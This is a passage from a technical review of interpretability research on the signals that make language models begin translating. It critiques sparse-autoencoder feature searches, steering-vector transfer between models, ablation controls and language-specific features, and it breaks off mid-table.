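The idea that two models share a feature assumes that a feature is a stable part of a model, which a second search would find again. Results from SAEs cast doubt on this even within one model. Training starts from random numbers, set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, rather than a full list of the features the model really uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional behaviour in an SAE does not guarantee reproducible features.

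More recent work is less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small early model, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, the same number as those in the translation study. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction within about 46 degrees of it, which is a fairly loose match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

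Removing the features that kept reappearing damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones, which mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the model's activity in every SAE, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided that region into different features.

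On this evidence, a feature that strongly affects translation is more likely than most to be stable, though GPT-2 is a very different model from Gemma 2. The existing translation results can't be used to check this, because Wu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used the SAEs that Google published for Gemma 2. The replication therefore doesn't show whether newly trained SAEs would contain feature 2291 or feature 5717. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right about the shared regions, the direction that starts a translation could be reproducible even if its feature number and exact boundaries are not.

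### Moving vectors between models

A few studies have moved steering vectors directly. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) takes a vector from a small model and converts it for a larger model of the same family. It first learns a matrix A and a constant vector p that predict the large model's internal activity from the small model's. A steering vector v from the small model then becomes

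v′ = Av + p

and goes into the residual stream of the large model. The matrix takes care of the different vector lengths. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also moved vectors successfully, from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion, and between GPT-2 models. It found that this works if the two models arrange their output vocabularies in a similar way.

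Moving a steering vector to another model family is harder. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) argues that models with different architectures need an explicit conversion between their internal spaces before steering can carry over. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared several conversion methods, using vectors that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. With the best method for each pair of models, vectors from a small Llama worked well in larger Llamas but much less well in Qwen2.5 models. Results also depended heavily on the method. Matching layers by their relative depth failed almost completely in the larger Llamas but beat every other method in one Qwen model.

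The gap between families resembles the pattern that Wu and colleagues claimed for translation, and it is better evidence for that pattern because these experiments put a signal from one model into another. But refusing is simpler than translating because it takes only one decision. A translation vector may have to set both the target language and the requirement to keep the same meaning, and converting it for another model could preserve one and lose the other.

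Steering a particular model often depends on whether the tools exist for it. Searching for features requires an SAE trained on that model or a close relative. The translation studies used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both 2024 models, and Nguyen and colleagues extended the search to Gemma 3, from 2025. Attention-head methods don't need an SAE, which made it easier for Lasnier and colleagues to include Qwen3. All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't use them on models offered only as online services.

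## What the validation tests establish

Steering that fails on some inputs or models can still show how translation starts in the models where it works, provided the tests behind it are sound. Some of these tests can prove much more than others, and the weakest is the filter that reduced 1,004 candidate features to 45. Wu and colleagues justify it by arguing that a task-specific feature should influence the residual stream consistently across contexts, but their equations don't measure this consistency.

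### What the consistency score compares

Because the decoder is linear, the influence vector of feature j is (α − aⱼ)·wⱼ, and the source sentence affects only its length. When Wu and colleagues rescale it to length one, for any α above aⱼ, it becomes

(α − aⱼ)·wⱼ / ((α − aⱼ)·|wⱼ|) = wⱼ / |wⱼ|

and the activation has dropped out. Suppose α is 50 and a feature has an activation of 3 on one sentence and 30 on another. The two vectors are 47w and 20w, which become identical after rescaling. A thousand sentences would give a thousand copies of the same vector and a score of exactly 1. The same holds for all 425,984 features, including any that respond only to commas.

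A single feature is always consistent with itself, so the score can only compare different features. It compares them by the angles between their decoder directions, which are fixed once the SAE has been trained. Translation affects the score only through the choice of candidate features.

The score has a simple form when every pair of features has the same cosine c. The matrix (1/n)·UᵀU has the same largest eigenvalue as (1/n)·UUᵀ, and UUᵀ is just the table of cosines between the features, with 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. If c is positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the vector that weights all features equally. Each row of the table adds up to 1 + (n − 1)c, so

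ρ = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Two features need a cosine similarity of 0.90 to reach the 0.95 threshold, and forty need about 0.949. Forty is realistic because 1,004 candidates across 26 layers average about 39 per layer. Forty random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would score about 0.03.

All this follows from the published equations, but the released code may compute something else, because the version of the test that Nguyen and colleagues describe compares one feature's effects on different prompts. A feature could fail that version if the change is recorded in a later layer than the feature's own. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Removing a feature always shifts the SAE's output along one fixed direction, and only later layers can make the effect depend on the context.

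If a group of forty features passed the filter, they would all point in nearly the same direction. SAE training is unlikely to produce such a group, because it penalises the number of active features and a single feature could represent that direction. This fits the poor alignment of most candidates, but it makes the few that scored above 0.95 harder to explain.

### Opposite features that pass as one

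Research on dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, suggests an explanation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's SAEs for the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They found that these features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They compared each feature with the others, multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and took the largest product. For most features active on more than 30% of tokens, this product was above 0.9. Neither cosine can be larger than 1 in magnitude, so the decoder directions of such an opposite pair must have a cosine below −0.9.

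The consistency score does not distinguish a direction from its opposite, because both lie on the same line. Two features with a cosine of −0.9 score (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95, which is the threshold. A filter meant to find features that do the same job can therefore pass two that push the residual stream in opposite directions.

Sun and colleagues list feature 2291 of layer 12 as one half of such a pair, with feature 13295. They list feature 3517 of layer 13 with feature 46. The layers and numbers match those of the two features that Wu and colleagues doubled, and all the evidence is that both are dense, so these are almost certainly the same features. (One passage in the translation study says that its features come from a different part of each layer, but the appendix names the residual-stream SAE.)

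Suppose a layer has forty candidates, all at right angles to each other except for one nearly opposite pair with a cosine of −0.95. The main direction of the group is the line that the pair shares. Both members align with it at about 0.99, and the other 38 candidates at 0. If every layer had one such pair, the search would end with 52 features, not far from the 45 that Wu and colleagues report.

This is a conjecture. It requires both members of a pair to be among the candidates, but two features with opposite encoder directions can hardly be active at the same token. They could, however, be active at different tokens of the same prompt, and the search checks three tokens. The real candidates are also not at right angles, since some medians were around 0.4. A full list of the 45 features would settle the question.

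### Features that are active on most text

The first stage of the search had no prompts for other tasks to compare with, and it excludes even less than the 60% threshold suggests, because a feature needs to be active at only one of three tokens. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens in any text, and the three tokens are independent, it is present in a prompt with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

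Features 2291 and 3517 are active on 60.2% and 63.8% of tokens in general text, so they would be present in about 94% and 95% of prompts on any subject. A feature needs to be active on only about 26% of tokens to pass the first stage. These figures assume that the three tokens are independent, which is probably not true, but they show that the first stage excludes little.

The obvious remedy is to put the same sentences into prompts that ask for something else, such as a summary or a reply, and keep only the features that are more active in the translation prompts. Lasnier and colleagues used corrupted prompts to make this kind of comparison for attention heads.

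Dense features may be meaningful. In a small GPT-2 model, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found the same two in every SAE it examined, one more active later in the text and the other earlier. It also found opposite pairs, which it attributed to a failure of the training procedure. Sun and colleagues disagree, based on a retraining experiment. They removed the part of layer 25's activity in Gemma-2-2B that the dense features occupy and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part occupied by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE did learn dense features. The model's own activity therefore seems to contain signals that are nearly always present.

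Sun and colleagues sorted dense features by what they seem to do. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter. The researchers classed features 2291 and 3517 as *context-binding*. Features in this class stay active over long stretches of text, and their meaning changes from one text to the next. For example, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

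To test this reading, Sun and colleagues had the base model continue passages of text, first without steering and then with steering towards each member of a pair. Another language model judged which member's examples the continuation resembled more. When the examples came from the same passage, it couldn't decide in 2.8% of cases for the pair containing feature 2291 and 3.6% for the pair containing feature 3517. When the examples came from other texts, those figures rose to 76.0% and 74.2%. Steering evidently changes what the model writes about, but the change depends on the preceding text. The researchers accept that the features might instead have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. They also report only the pairs on which steering worked best.

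If this is right, doubling feature 2291 may improve translation even if the feature has nothing to do with translation. A translation prompt contains at least two things a reply could address, the request to translate and the subject of the sentence. A model that chats about the sentence is responding to its subject. Doubling a feature that tracks what is currently important could make the model more likely to respond to the request instead. This would explain why none of Neuronpedia's descriptions of the feature mentions translation, and why the effect carried over to other target languages. If so, doubling the feature should also help the model follow other instructions, such as to summarise a text or correct its spelling. Wu and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because all their prompts asked for a translation.

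### What removing a component can show

Wu and colleagues report no test of their features on other tasks. Ablating the high-consistency features of the last layer might have ruined summaries and answers to questions as well as translations. If so, the features would be necessary for translation only because they are necessary for writing any sensible text. Kharlapenko and colleagues did compare tasks, and found that removing one task's nodes mostly left the others intact, except for related tasks such as other translations.

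Setting a feature to zero is also a more drastic change for a dense feature than for an ordinary one. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose zero over the feature's average activation because SAE features are inactive most of the time, so zero is their usual state. This isn't true of a feature that is active on 60% of tokens. Setting it to zero removes an input that later layers usually receive, which may disrupt them whatever the task. Replacing the activation with its average would be a fairer test.

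The comparison with low-consistency features has a related weakness. Zeroing a feature with an activation of 30 has ten times the immediate effect of zeroing one with an activation of 3. Wu and colleagues grouped their candidates by alignment and don't report matching the groups for activation strength, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the size of the disturbance. Lasnier and colleagues' random heads are a useful control for general damage, especially since the researchers drew new ones for every output, but random heads may contribute less than the selected ones to begin with. Neither control can show whether a model needs the same components for other tasks.

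Using an SAE trained on the base model is less of a problem for the steering than for its interpretation. Adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream is a valid intervention wherever the direction comes from, and its effect can be judged from the output. But the SAE also determines how active the feature is, and so how far doubling its activation shifts the stream. The descriptions on Neuronpedia and the experiments by Sun and colleagues also concern the base model. A feature that follows the topic of a web page in that model could have acquired a more specific role during instruction tuning.

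If researchers pass the residual stream through an SAE and put the imperfect reconstruction back into the model, the output changes even if they leave every feature alone, and this change could be mistaken for a feature's effect. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back in one experiment and comparing two reconstructions that differ only in the feature under study in another. Wu and colleagues don't say how they handled the error, but it probably didn't matter much, because changing the low-consistency features had almost no effect.

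Even with perfect controls, none of the ablations would show that a feature is strictly necessary for translation. When Nguyen and colleagues set their best feature to zero, the share of outputs that counted as translations fell from 64.4% to 47.1%. That is still about three quarters of the original rate, so the model must have other ways to start translating.

### Features that several tasks share

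The best evidence so far on whether translation has features of its own comes from the July 2026 study by Hoang and colleagues. They compared four tasks that a model has to work out from the prompt:

- *Translation* of single words, with an instruction such as "Translate English words into German" and several examples.
- *Copying*, where a sequence of random words appears twice and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
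- *Labelling*, where random pairs of words stand for other random words. If "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", the model has to write "find" when both appear in a list.
- *Rule completion* with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".

For each task, they wrote 50,000 prompts that the base Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. They examined the residual stream after layer 12 with three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 features. A feature counted as belonging to a task if it was active at the last token of at least 90% of the task's prompts and was active across nearly all the sets of examples. This gave 14 to 27 features for translation, depending on the SAE.

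Many of these features were also consistently active on other tasks. In one SAE, 16 features were active on nearly every translation prompt, and 14 were active on nearly every prompt for labelling, a task that has nothing to do with languages. The Jaccard index for the two sets was 0.36, which means they shared eight features, half of the translation set. The amount of sharing depends on the SAE. In the one with the least, no two tasks had an index above 0.13.

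Hoang and colleagues' selection rule resembles the first stage of Wu and colleagues' search, with a stricter threshold and one token instead of three. If this stricter rule still lets in so many general features, the looser one presumably lets in more. But Hoang and colleagues used different SAEs, so their results don't show whether feature 2291 is one of the shared features.

They then set all the features of a task to zero at the last token. As a control, they did the same to 20 random sets of other features with similar activation frequency and strength.

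| SAE design | Translation features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |

Accuracy before removal was 100% because the test included only words the model had translated correctly. The selected features clearly matter more than other features of similar activity. But the reported figures cover only each set's effect on its own task, so the loss in translation accuracy could come from the shared features, from those found only for translation, or from both. Removing the eight shared features and the other eight separately would show which. The labelling task was much more sensitive to removal. In the SAE where translation suffered most, removing the 14 labelling features left labelling accuracy at 19.9%.

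Hoang and colleagues mainly study how the effect of a single feature varies from prompt to prompt. They removed one feature at a time on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had a fixed effect on the output, these changes would all point in the same direction. None of the 57 translation features in the three SAEs met this test, and only three of the 239 features selected for all four tasks did. Even among features connected with facts about which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did.

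The features may still be useful for translation. As Hoang and colleagues point out, a feature shared by all translation prompts has to support a different word each time, such as "Apfel" for "apple" and "Stuhl" for "chair". A feature that starts the same operation on every prompt would show this pattern, so a search that kept only features with a consistent effect on the output could discard the features it was meant to find. However, a feature could promote a chat model's opening words every time, because "Translation:" suits any sentence.

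Hoang and colleagues conclude that a fixed steering vector may be unsuitable for operations like these. Lasnier and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, since they got good translations with fixed vectors. But their vectors come from whole attention heads, and the heads that carry out the translation could still respond to each sentence.

### Detecting a task and starting it

Hoang and colleagues also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that how well an SAE feature steers a model depends on its type. *Input features* mainly capture patterns in the model's input, while *output features* have an understandable effect on the text it generates. Choosing features by their activity, as Wu and colleagues do in the first stage of their search, favours input features. A feature that responds to the word "Translate" will be active on every translation prompt, whether or not the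 rest of the model uses it.

This may explain why 41 of 42 features did little when doubled in the replication by Nguyen and colleagues. Other studies select components by their effect on the output from the start. Task vector cleaning keeps a feature only if it helps produce the right answers, and activation patching keeps a head only if it makes the correct token more likely. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on the output only after they had selected their features, and for most of the 45 features they measured it only in groups.

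The two types overlap in practice. Kharlapenko and colleagues' task-detection features look like input features, yet steering with one also helped the model perform the matching task, and the benefit was mostly limited to that task and similar ones. A feature that detects a task can start it if the feature's activation causes later layers to carry it out.

### Starting a translation that nobody asked for

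To show that a signal is sufficient, researchers have to insert it where it is missing. Doubling a feature can't do this, because it has no effect on an inactive feature. Wu and colleagues' prompts also asked for a translation and named the target language, so their result shows that a stronger signal can help a model follow a translation request. It doesn't show that the feature could make the model translate without being asked. Nguyen and colleagues' replication has the same limitation.

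A suitable test would add a fixed multiple of w₂₂₉₁ to the residual stream in three kinds of prompt:

1. A sentence on its own. A feature that starts translation should produce a translation into some language, though not necessarily the right one.
2. A sentence with a request to do something else, such as summarise it. A feature that starts translation should compete with the request, whereas a feature that follows the current instruction should improve the summary.
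3. A sentence with a request to translate it, on inputs where the feature is inactive.

The task-vector studies meet the main requirement. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues inserted their vectors after a bare word, which gives no hint that the answer should be in French. Kharlapenko and colleagues did the same with single SAE features, so theirs is the closest existing test of whether one feature can start a translation. They report the relative improvement in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct answers), not how many words the model translated. If a feature raises the probability of the right word from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the loss falls a good deal, but the model will still write something else.

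Lasnier and colleagues have the strongest evidence of sufficiency for whole sentences, because they used an instruction-free prompt and scored the complete output. They showed sufficiency for a set of heads, about 1% of each kind, rather than for a single component. But their test prompt had the same Q-and-A format as the prompts that supplied the vectors. A harder test would be to start a translation in the middle of ordinary text, as Todd and colleagues did with single words and short phrases.

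### Whether the opening labels cause the improvement

Wu and colleagues call the rise in labels such as "Translation:" a direct causal pathway to better translations. But doubling the feature could produce the label and the translation independently. Their Arabic results suggest a loose connection at most. The share of outputs with a label rose by 30.7 percentage points, while the share of unfaithful outputs fell by 13.0 points with feature 2291 doubled and by 9.7 with feature 3517. More than half of the additional labels therefore probably went to outputs that were already faithful or stayed unfaithful.

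Translations can also improve without a label. In Nguyen and colleagues' example about strikes in Germany, amplification made the model start directly in Chinese. They doubled their feature only at the last token of the prompt, so the improvement doesn't require amplifying it at later tokens. This fits the idea that the first word determines the rest, but it isn't conclusive, because attention heads can still carry the altered activity from that position to later tokens.

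Besides writing the label into the unmodified model's reply, researchers could double the feature but prevent the model from writing any label. The improvement should disappear if the label is responsible for it and remain if the label is a by-product. It would also help to test the labels separately, because "Translation:" names only the task and "Russian:" names only the language. Under the two-signal account, "Translation:" should help a model that would otherwise chat, and "Russian:" should help one that would otherwise translate into the wrong language.

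### Which study ran which test

The table lists the main tests relevant to translation. Only two teams, Kharlapenko and colleagues (on single words) and Lasnier and colleagues (on whole sentences), tested all three properties and used prompts without the signal in the sufficiency test. A dash means the study's main experiments did not include that test.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
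|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Zeroed groups of features | Doubled features in prompts that asked for a translation | Compared groups with high and low consistency |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Zeroed single features | Doubled features in prompts that asked for a translation | Compared 42 features with each other |
| Hendel and colleagues | – | Inserted a task vector after a bare word | Inserted it against examples of another task (not translation) |
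| Todd and colleagues | – | Added a function vector to prompts without examples | Chose heads by comparison with shuffled examples |
| Da Silva and colleagues | – | Repeated both recipes on up to 36 models | – |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Removed each task's most important nodes | Added single features to prompts without examples | Tried both operations on other tasks |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Zeroed heads in prompts with an instruction | Added head outputs to bare sentences | Compared with random heads and corrupted one signal at a time |
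| Wang and colleagues | – | Added head outputs in prompts that named both languages | Chose heads by comparison with shuffled examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disabled heads one after another | – | Compared with random heads |
| Hoang and colleagues | Zeroed sets of features | – | Compared with matched random features and looked for overlap between tasks |

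## Whether one signal serves every language

A signal that makes a model translate into Chinese could mean "translate" in general or "translate into Chinese" specifically. A model that handles 100 languages has 9,900 ordered pairs of source and target language, so if every pair has its own signal, researchers would have to find 9,900 signals. If the two-signal account is right, they would need only 101, one for meaning and one for each language.

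### From Chinese to Japanese, Russian and Arabic

Wu and colleagues found features 2291 and 3517 using English-to-Chinese prompts. They then doubled both features while Gemma-2-2B-IT translated about 900 English sentences into each of three other languages.

| Target language | COMET: unmodified | COMET: 2291 doubled | COMET: 3517 doubled | Hallucination rate: unmodified | Hallucination rate: 2291 doubled | Hallucination rate: 3517 doubled |
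|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 44.80 | 47.62 | 47.95 | 30.76% | 17.89% | 20.36% |
| Russian | 54.36 | 55.59 | 57.20 | 29.46% | 16.37% | 19.26% |
| Arabic | 40.52 | 42.02 | 42.38 | 42.48% | 29.47% | 32.76% |

Doubling feature 2291 lowered the hallucination rate by about 9 percentage points for Chinese and about 13 for each of the other languages. If the feature meant "write Chinese", doubling it should have produced Chinese replies to requests for Arabic, which would have counted as failures. Doubling it also corrected different kinds of failure. In the published examples, the unmodified model elaborated on the topic when the prompt asked for Russian or Japanese, and continued the English text when it asked for Arabic.

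The COMET gains are less impressive, at about 1 to 3 points. If the whole gain from feature 2291 came from the outputs that stopped being unfaithful, each improved on average by about 50 points for Chinese, but only 22 for Japanese, 12 for Arabic and 9 for Russian. Either many of the new translations in the last three languages were poor, or doubling the feature made some other outputs worse. Feature 3517 prevented fewer failures than feature 2291 in all three languages but raised COMET more, which fits the second explanation.

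These results don't show that the feature means only "translate". The prompts always named the target language, and we can't tell from the hallucination rate whether wrong-language outputs or failures to translate became rarer. Every language pair also starts from English, so a feature that meant "write something other than English" could give the same results. Kharlapenko and colleagues found separate features for translating into and out of English. Doubling feature 2291 on requests to translate from Chinese into English would help distinguish the two meanings.

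### Function vectors from a single language pair

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether a vector built from one target language helps with others. They used Todd and colleagues' recipe on three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. They built one vector from English words with French translations, one from German translations and one from Spanish, with about 5,000 word pairs for each. They then added each vector to prompts without examples, using the formula

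h′ = h + α·|h|·v/|v|

where |h| is the length of the residual-stream vector. These vectors get longer from layer to layer, so scaling the addition by |h| keeps it equally strong in relative terms.

The test covered 120 other English words and ten target languages: French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each word they computed

gain = rank of the correct token without the vector − rank with the vector

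A token's rank is its place in the list of all possible next tokens, sorted from most to least probable. The average gain was positive for all ten languages, although each vector came from only one language. The same middle layers worked best for every vector.

A better rank is much weaker evidence than a correct translation, because the model normally writes a token near the top of the list. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can climb from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still be far from the top. That would count as a gain of 5,000, and a French word that climbed from third to first would gain only 2, although only the French word would then appear in the output. The largest average gains were for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct tokens started much lower. A vector that made all non-English words more probable would also improve the rank of correct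 translations. To rule this out, one could check whether unrelated words in the same languages rise just as much. Translation accuracy, which Todd and colleagues and Da Silva and colleagues measured, would be even more informative.

The tokens that gained the most probability suggest that the vectors carry the word's meaning. For "password", the largest gain in Gemma-2-2B was 11 percentage points for the Italian "parola", although none of the vectors came from Italian. French, Spanish and Russian words had the next largest gains. In Llama-3.2-3B, the Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained half a point or less. So a vector can make a word much more likely in one language and only slightly more likely in others.

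However, many of the tokens that gained in Gemma-2-2B are English. The list for "fridge" begins with "refrigerator", and the list for "swimmer" includes "swimmers" and "swimming". This looks more like a signal to express the same meaning than to change language. The search method may explain why, since comparing against shuffled examples tends to miss the heads that carry the language.

Laiyk and colleagues also compared the ten highest-ranked heads for each target language. Eight were the same for every language in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B, and six in Tiny Aya. The researchers think this overlap explains why a vector from one language helps with others. But Todd and colleagues found that the same heads in GPT-J served unrelated tasks, such as opposites and capitals, so some of the overlap may come from heads that carry any task the examples show. Comparing these heads with the top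 heads for opposites in the same three models would show how much.

Finally, they removed the vector's direction from the residual stream:

h′ = h − α·(h·u)·u

The vector u is the original vector rescaled to length one, and h·u measures how far h extends in that direction. Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along u. Correct translations fell in rank, including those in languages that were not used to derive the vector. Accuracy hardly changed on 11 tests of other abilities, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Laiyk and colleagues report a change of at most 1 to 2 percentage points, but their table shows a 3-point drop for Gemma-2-2B on a set of yes-or-no questions. Three of the tests were in German, Spanish and French, so the models could still answer questions in those languages without the direction.

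This is better evidence of specificity than Wu and colleagues offer, since they did not test other tasks. It would be stronger if the tests had included other tasks that the model has to work out from examples, such as giving opposites. If the signal were a general one for following examples, removing it could still badly damage translation without affecting multiple-choice scores.

### Swapping meaning vectors between pairs

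Lasnier and colleagues ran a more direct test that scored whole translations. In Gemma-3-12B, they took language-head vectors from one translation direction, such as English to French, and translation-head vectors from another, such as English to Japanese. They used these vectors to steer 1% of each kind of head on bare sentences and checked whether the model still translated into French. They repeated this with combinations of their 20 translation directions.

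The scores depended on the source of the language vectors but hardly at all on the source of the meaning vectors. For most languages, a meaning vector from another language pair worked about as well as the pair's own. If the meaning vectors had contained a strong preference for Japanese, the French translations should have been worse.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared the vectors by averaging the output of the strongest head of each kind in each translation direction, then computing the cosine similarity between directions. For the translation head, the similarities were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, which means that 49% to 81% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. As a baseline, they averaged the same heads' outputs on 1,000 passages from a collection of educational web pages. The similarity to this baseline was close to zero, so the heads don't produce the same output regardless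 of the text.

Similarity was highest, around 0.9, between translation directions that shared a source or target language. The meaning vectors therefore contain some information about the languages, though evidently too little to affect the swaps much.

By contrast, the vectors from the language head were highly similar when they shared a target language, and otherwise their similarity mostly fell to the baseline. The exceptions were Japanese and Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and Spanish and French, pairs that are related or share part of their script. Steering with a vector for one language in a pair might sometimes produce the other, but the similarities alone don't show this.

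The swaps are the best evidence so far that one signal for meaning serves many languages. They don't show that this signal is specific to translation, because paraphrasing or copying a sentence also requires an output with the same meaning. A meaning vector from a paraphrasing prompt might work just as well when a language vector supplies the target language. That would fit the finding that Laiyk and colleagues' vectors promoted English synonyms.

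### Features for a single language

If the signal for meaning is largely the same for every language, something else has to determine which language the model writes. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features connected with individual languages in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used translations of the same sentences in ten languages, so that the texts differed in language but not in content. For each feature and language L they computed

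ν = average activation on text in L − average activation on the other nine languages

A feature with an average activation of 40 on French and 2 on the others would score 38 for French. For most languages, one feature in a layer scored far higher than the rest. For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B is strongly active on Chinese and barely active on other languages.

These features respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as to individual characters or words. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences in one language that ended with a noun from another. After a Spanish beginning, the Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. These changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. One would expect a signal that helps to set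 the language of the next word to depend on context in this way.

They then removed the directions of a language's top two features, using the same kind of projection as Laiyk and colleagues. Text in that language became much harder for the model to predict, while text in other languages was far less affected. In some layers, removing both French features together did more damage to French than the combined damage from removing each one separately. This could mean that each feature partly makes up for the loss of the other. The features are not always exclusive to one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish.

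The ablation doesn't show whether these features select a language or help the model write it. French text would become harder to predict if the model lost either French grammar or the signal that the text is in French. Steering distinguishes these two roles better. Deng and colleagues gave the models text in one language and tried to make them continue in another. They built a steering vector from the difference between the models' average activity on the two languages, and added it only at tokens where the original language's features were active. This condition let them steer three consecutive layers, whereas steering more than one layer without it worked worse.

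The conditional version produced a continuation in the intended language 72% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and language. It succeeded more often than unconditional steering of one layer in 21 of 27 comparisons, and did less harm to the prediction of other languages in 25 of the 27.

A successful continuation only has to be in the right language, not match the meaning of anything in the prompt. These features therefore supply at most half of what translation needs, and would have to be combined with an instruction or a meaning vector to produce a translation. Similarly, when Lasnier and colleagues steered language heads alone, the outputs were always French but not always translations. The heads may activate the language features by copying the target language from earlier in the prompt, but no one has traced that connection.

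In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced how its features influenced one another. According to Anthropic's summary, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in every language tested. These led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The sharing of features across languages also increased with model size.

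In this experiment, the model finds an opposite, and the language matters only when the model puts the answer into a word. A translation signal could work the same way, with one operation for all languages and a separate choice of output language. The result is consistent with Brinton and colleagues' view that models translate through a shared representation. But nobody asked the model to translate, so the experiment doesn't show what makes a translation start.

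### Low-resource languages

Most of this evidence comes from languages with plenty of text online. Wu and colleagues tested Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, and the least-represented language in Laiyk and colleagues' tests was probably Hindi. Deng and colleagues list the lack of low-resource languages as a limitation and add that their SAEs were not trained on carefully chosen multilingual text. An SAE trained on little Swahili text may have no clear Swahili feature even if the model has a usable signal for the language.

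Lasnier and colleagues found the main exception in their work with Swahili and Wolof. Wolof, a language of Senegal and its neighbours, breaks the pattern in the swaps, and its directions had the lowest cosine similarities for both kinds of head, about 0.3 below the others. They attribute this to the small amount of Wolof in the training data. If the model processes the example translations poorly, its activity on them will contain only a weak signal that they are translations.

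One could try to get around this by using the meaning vector from English-to-French translation and only the language vector from Wolof. That might help the model start, but it would still have to write Wolof, and a steering vector can't supply words the model never learned. For such languages, failure to start and lack of knowledge are likely to occur together, so even a perfect task-initiation feature would probably improve scores less than it does for Chinese.

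The language signal can be uncertain, as it is for Swahili. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the top language head promotes common Swahili words such as "kwa" and "katika". In the four-billion-parameter model, the top head mostly promotes English words for places and people, such as "Tanzania", "Kenyan" and "Africans", and in the 12-billion-parameter model it promotes hardly any Swahili words. Lists of promoted words are only a rough guide to what a vector does, but there is no sign here that the signal becomes clearer in larger models.

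### Translation into English

The evidence on translation into English is uneven. Laiyk et al. and Wu et al. tested only translation out of English. Deng et al. left English out of their ablation and steering experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages in these models. So there is no evidence that the SAE features for starting a translation work for translation into English, or that an English feature could keep a model writing in English.

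Half of the 20 directions that Lasnier and colleagues tested were into English, and steering worked there too. They swapped vectors in both directions, and the scores changed little when a meaning vector came from a pair with English on the other side. This seems to conflict with the separate features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found. The two results could both hold if a feature for translating into English combines the signal for meaning with the choice of English, while the attention heads keep the two mostly separate. The studies also used different models, and Kharlapenko and colleagues tested only single words.

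Translation into English depends less on the language signal, since removing language heads left the output in English. A model that fails in this direction therefore probably lacks the signal for meaning, which makes translation into English a good test for feature 2291. Wu and colleagues could reverse their English-Chinese sentence pairs and double the feature without searching for new features. Fewer failures would show that the feature does more than push the model away from English.

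Language pairs without English are a larger gap. All 20 translation directions in Lasnier and colleagues' study are to or from English, so it is unknown whether their meaning vectors would start a translation from Japanese into Arabic. Deng and colleagues switched models between languages such as French and Japanese, but only when the models were continuing a text.

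## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A signal that starts translation in many languages is only useful in practice if steering with it does something that a clearer request or a little training can't. Wu and colleagues make the most direct comparison with training, because they also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-IT (trained its weights further) on English sentences with Chinese translations.

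| Gemma-2-2B-IT, English to Chinese | COMET | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.62 | 19.15% |
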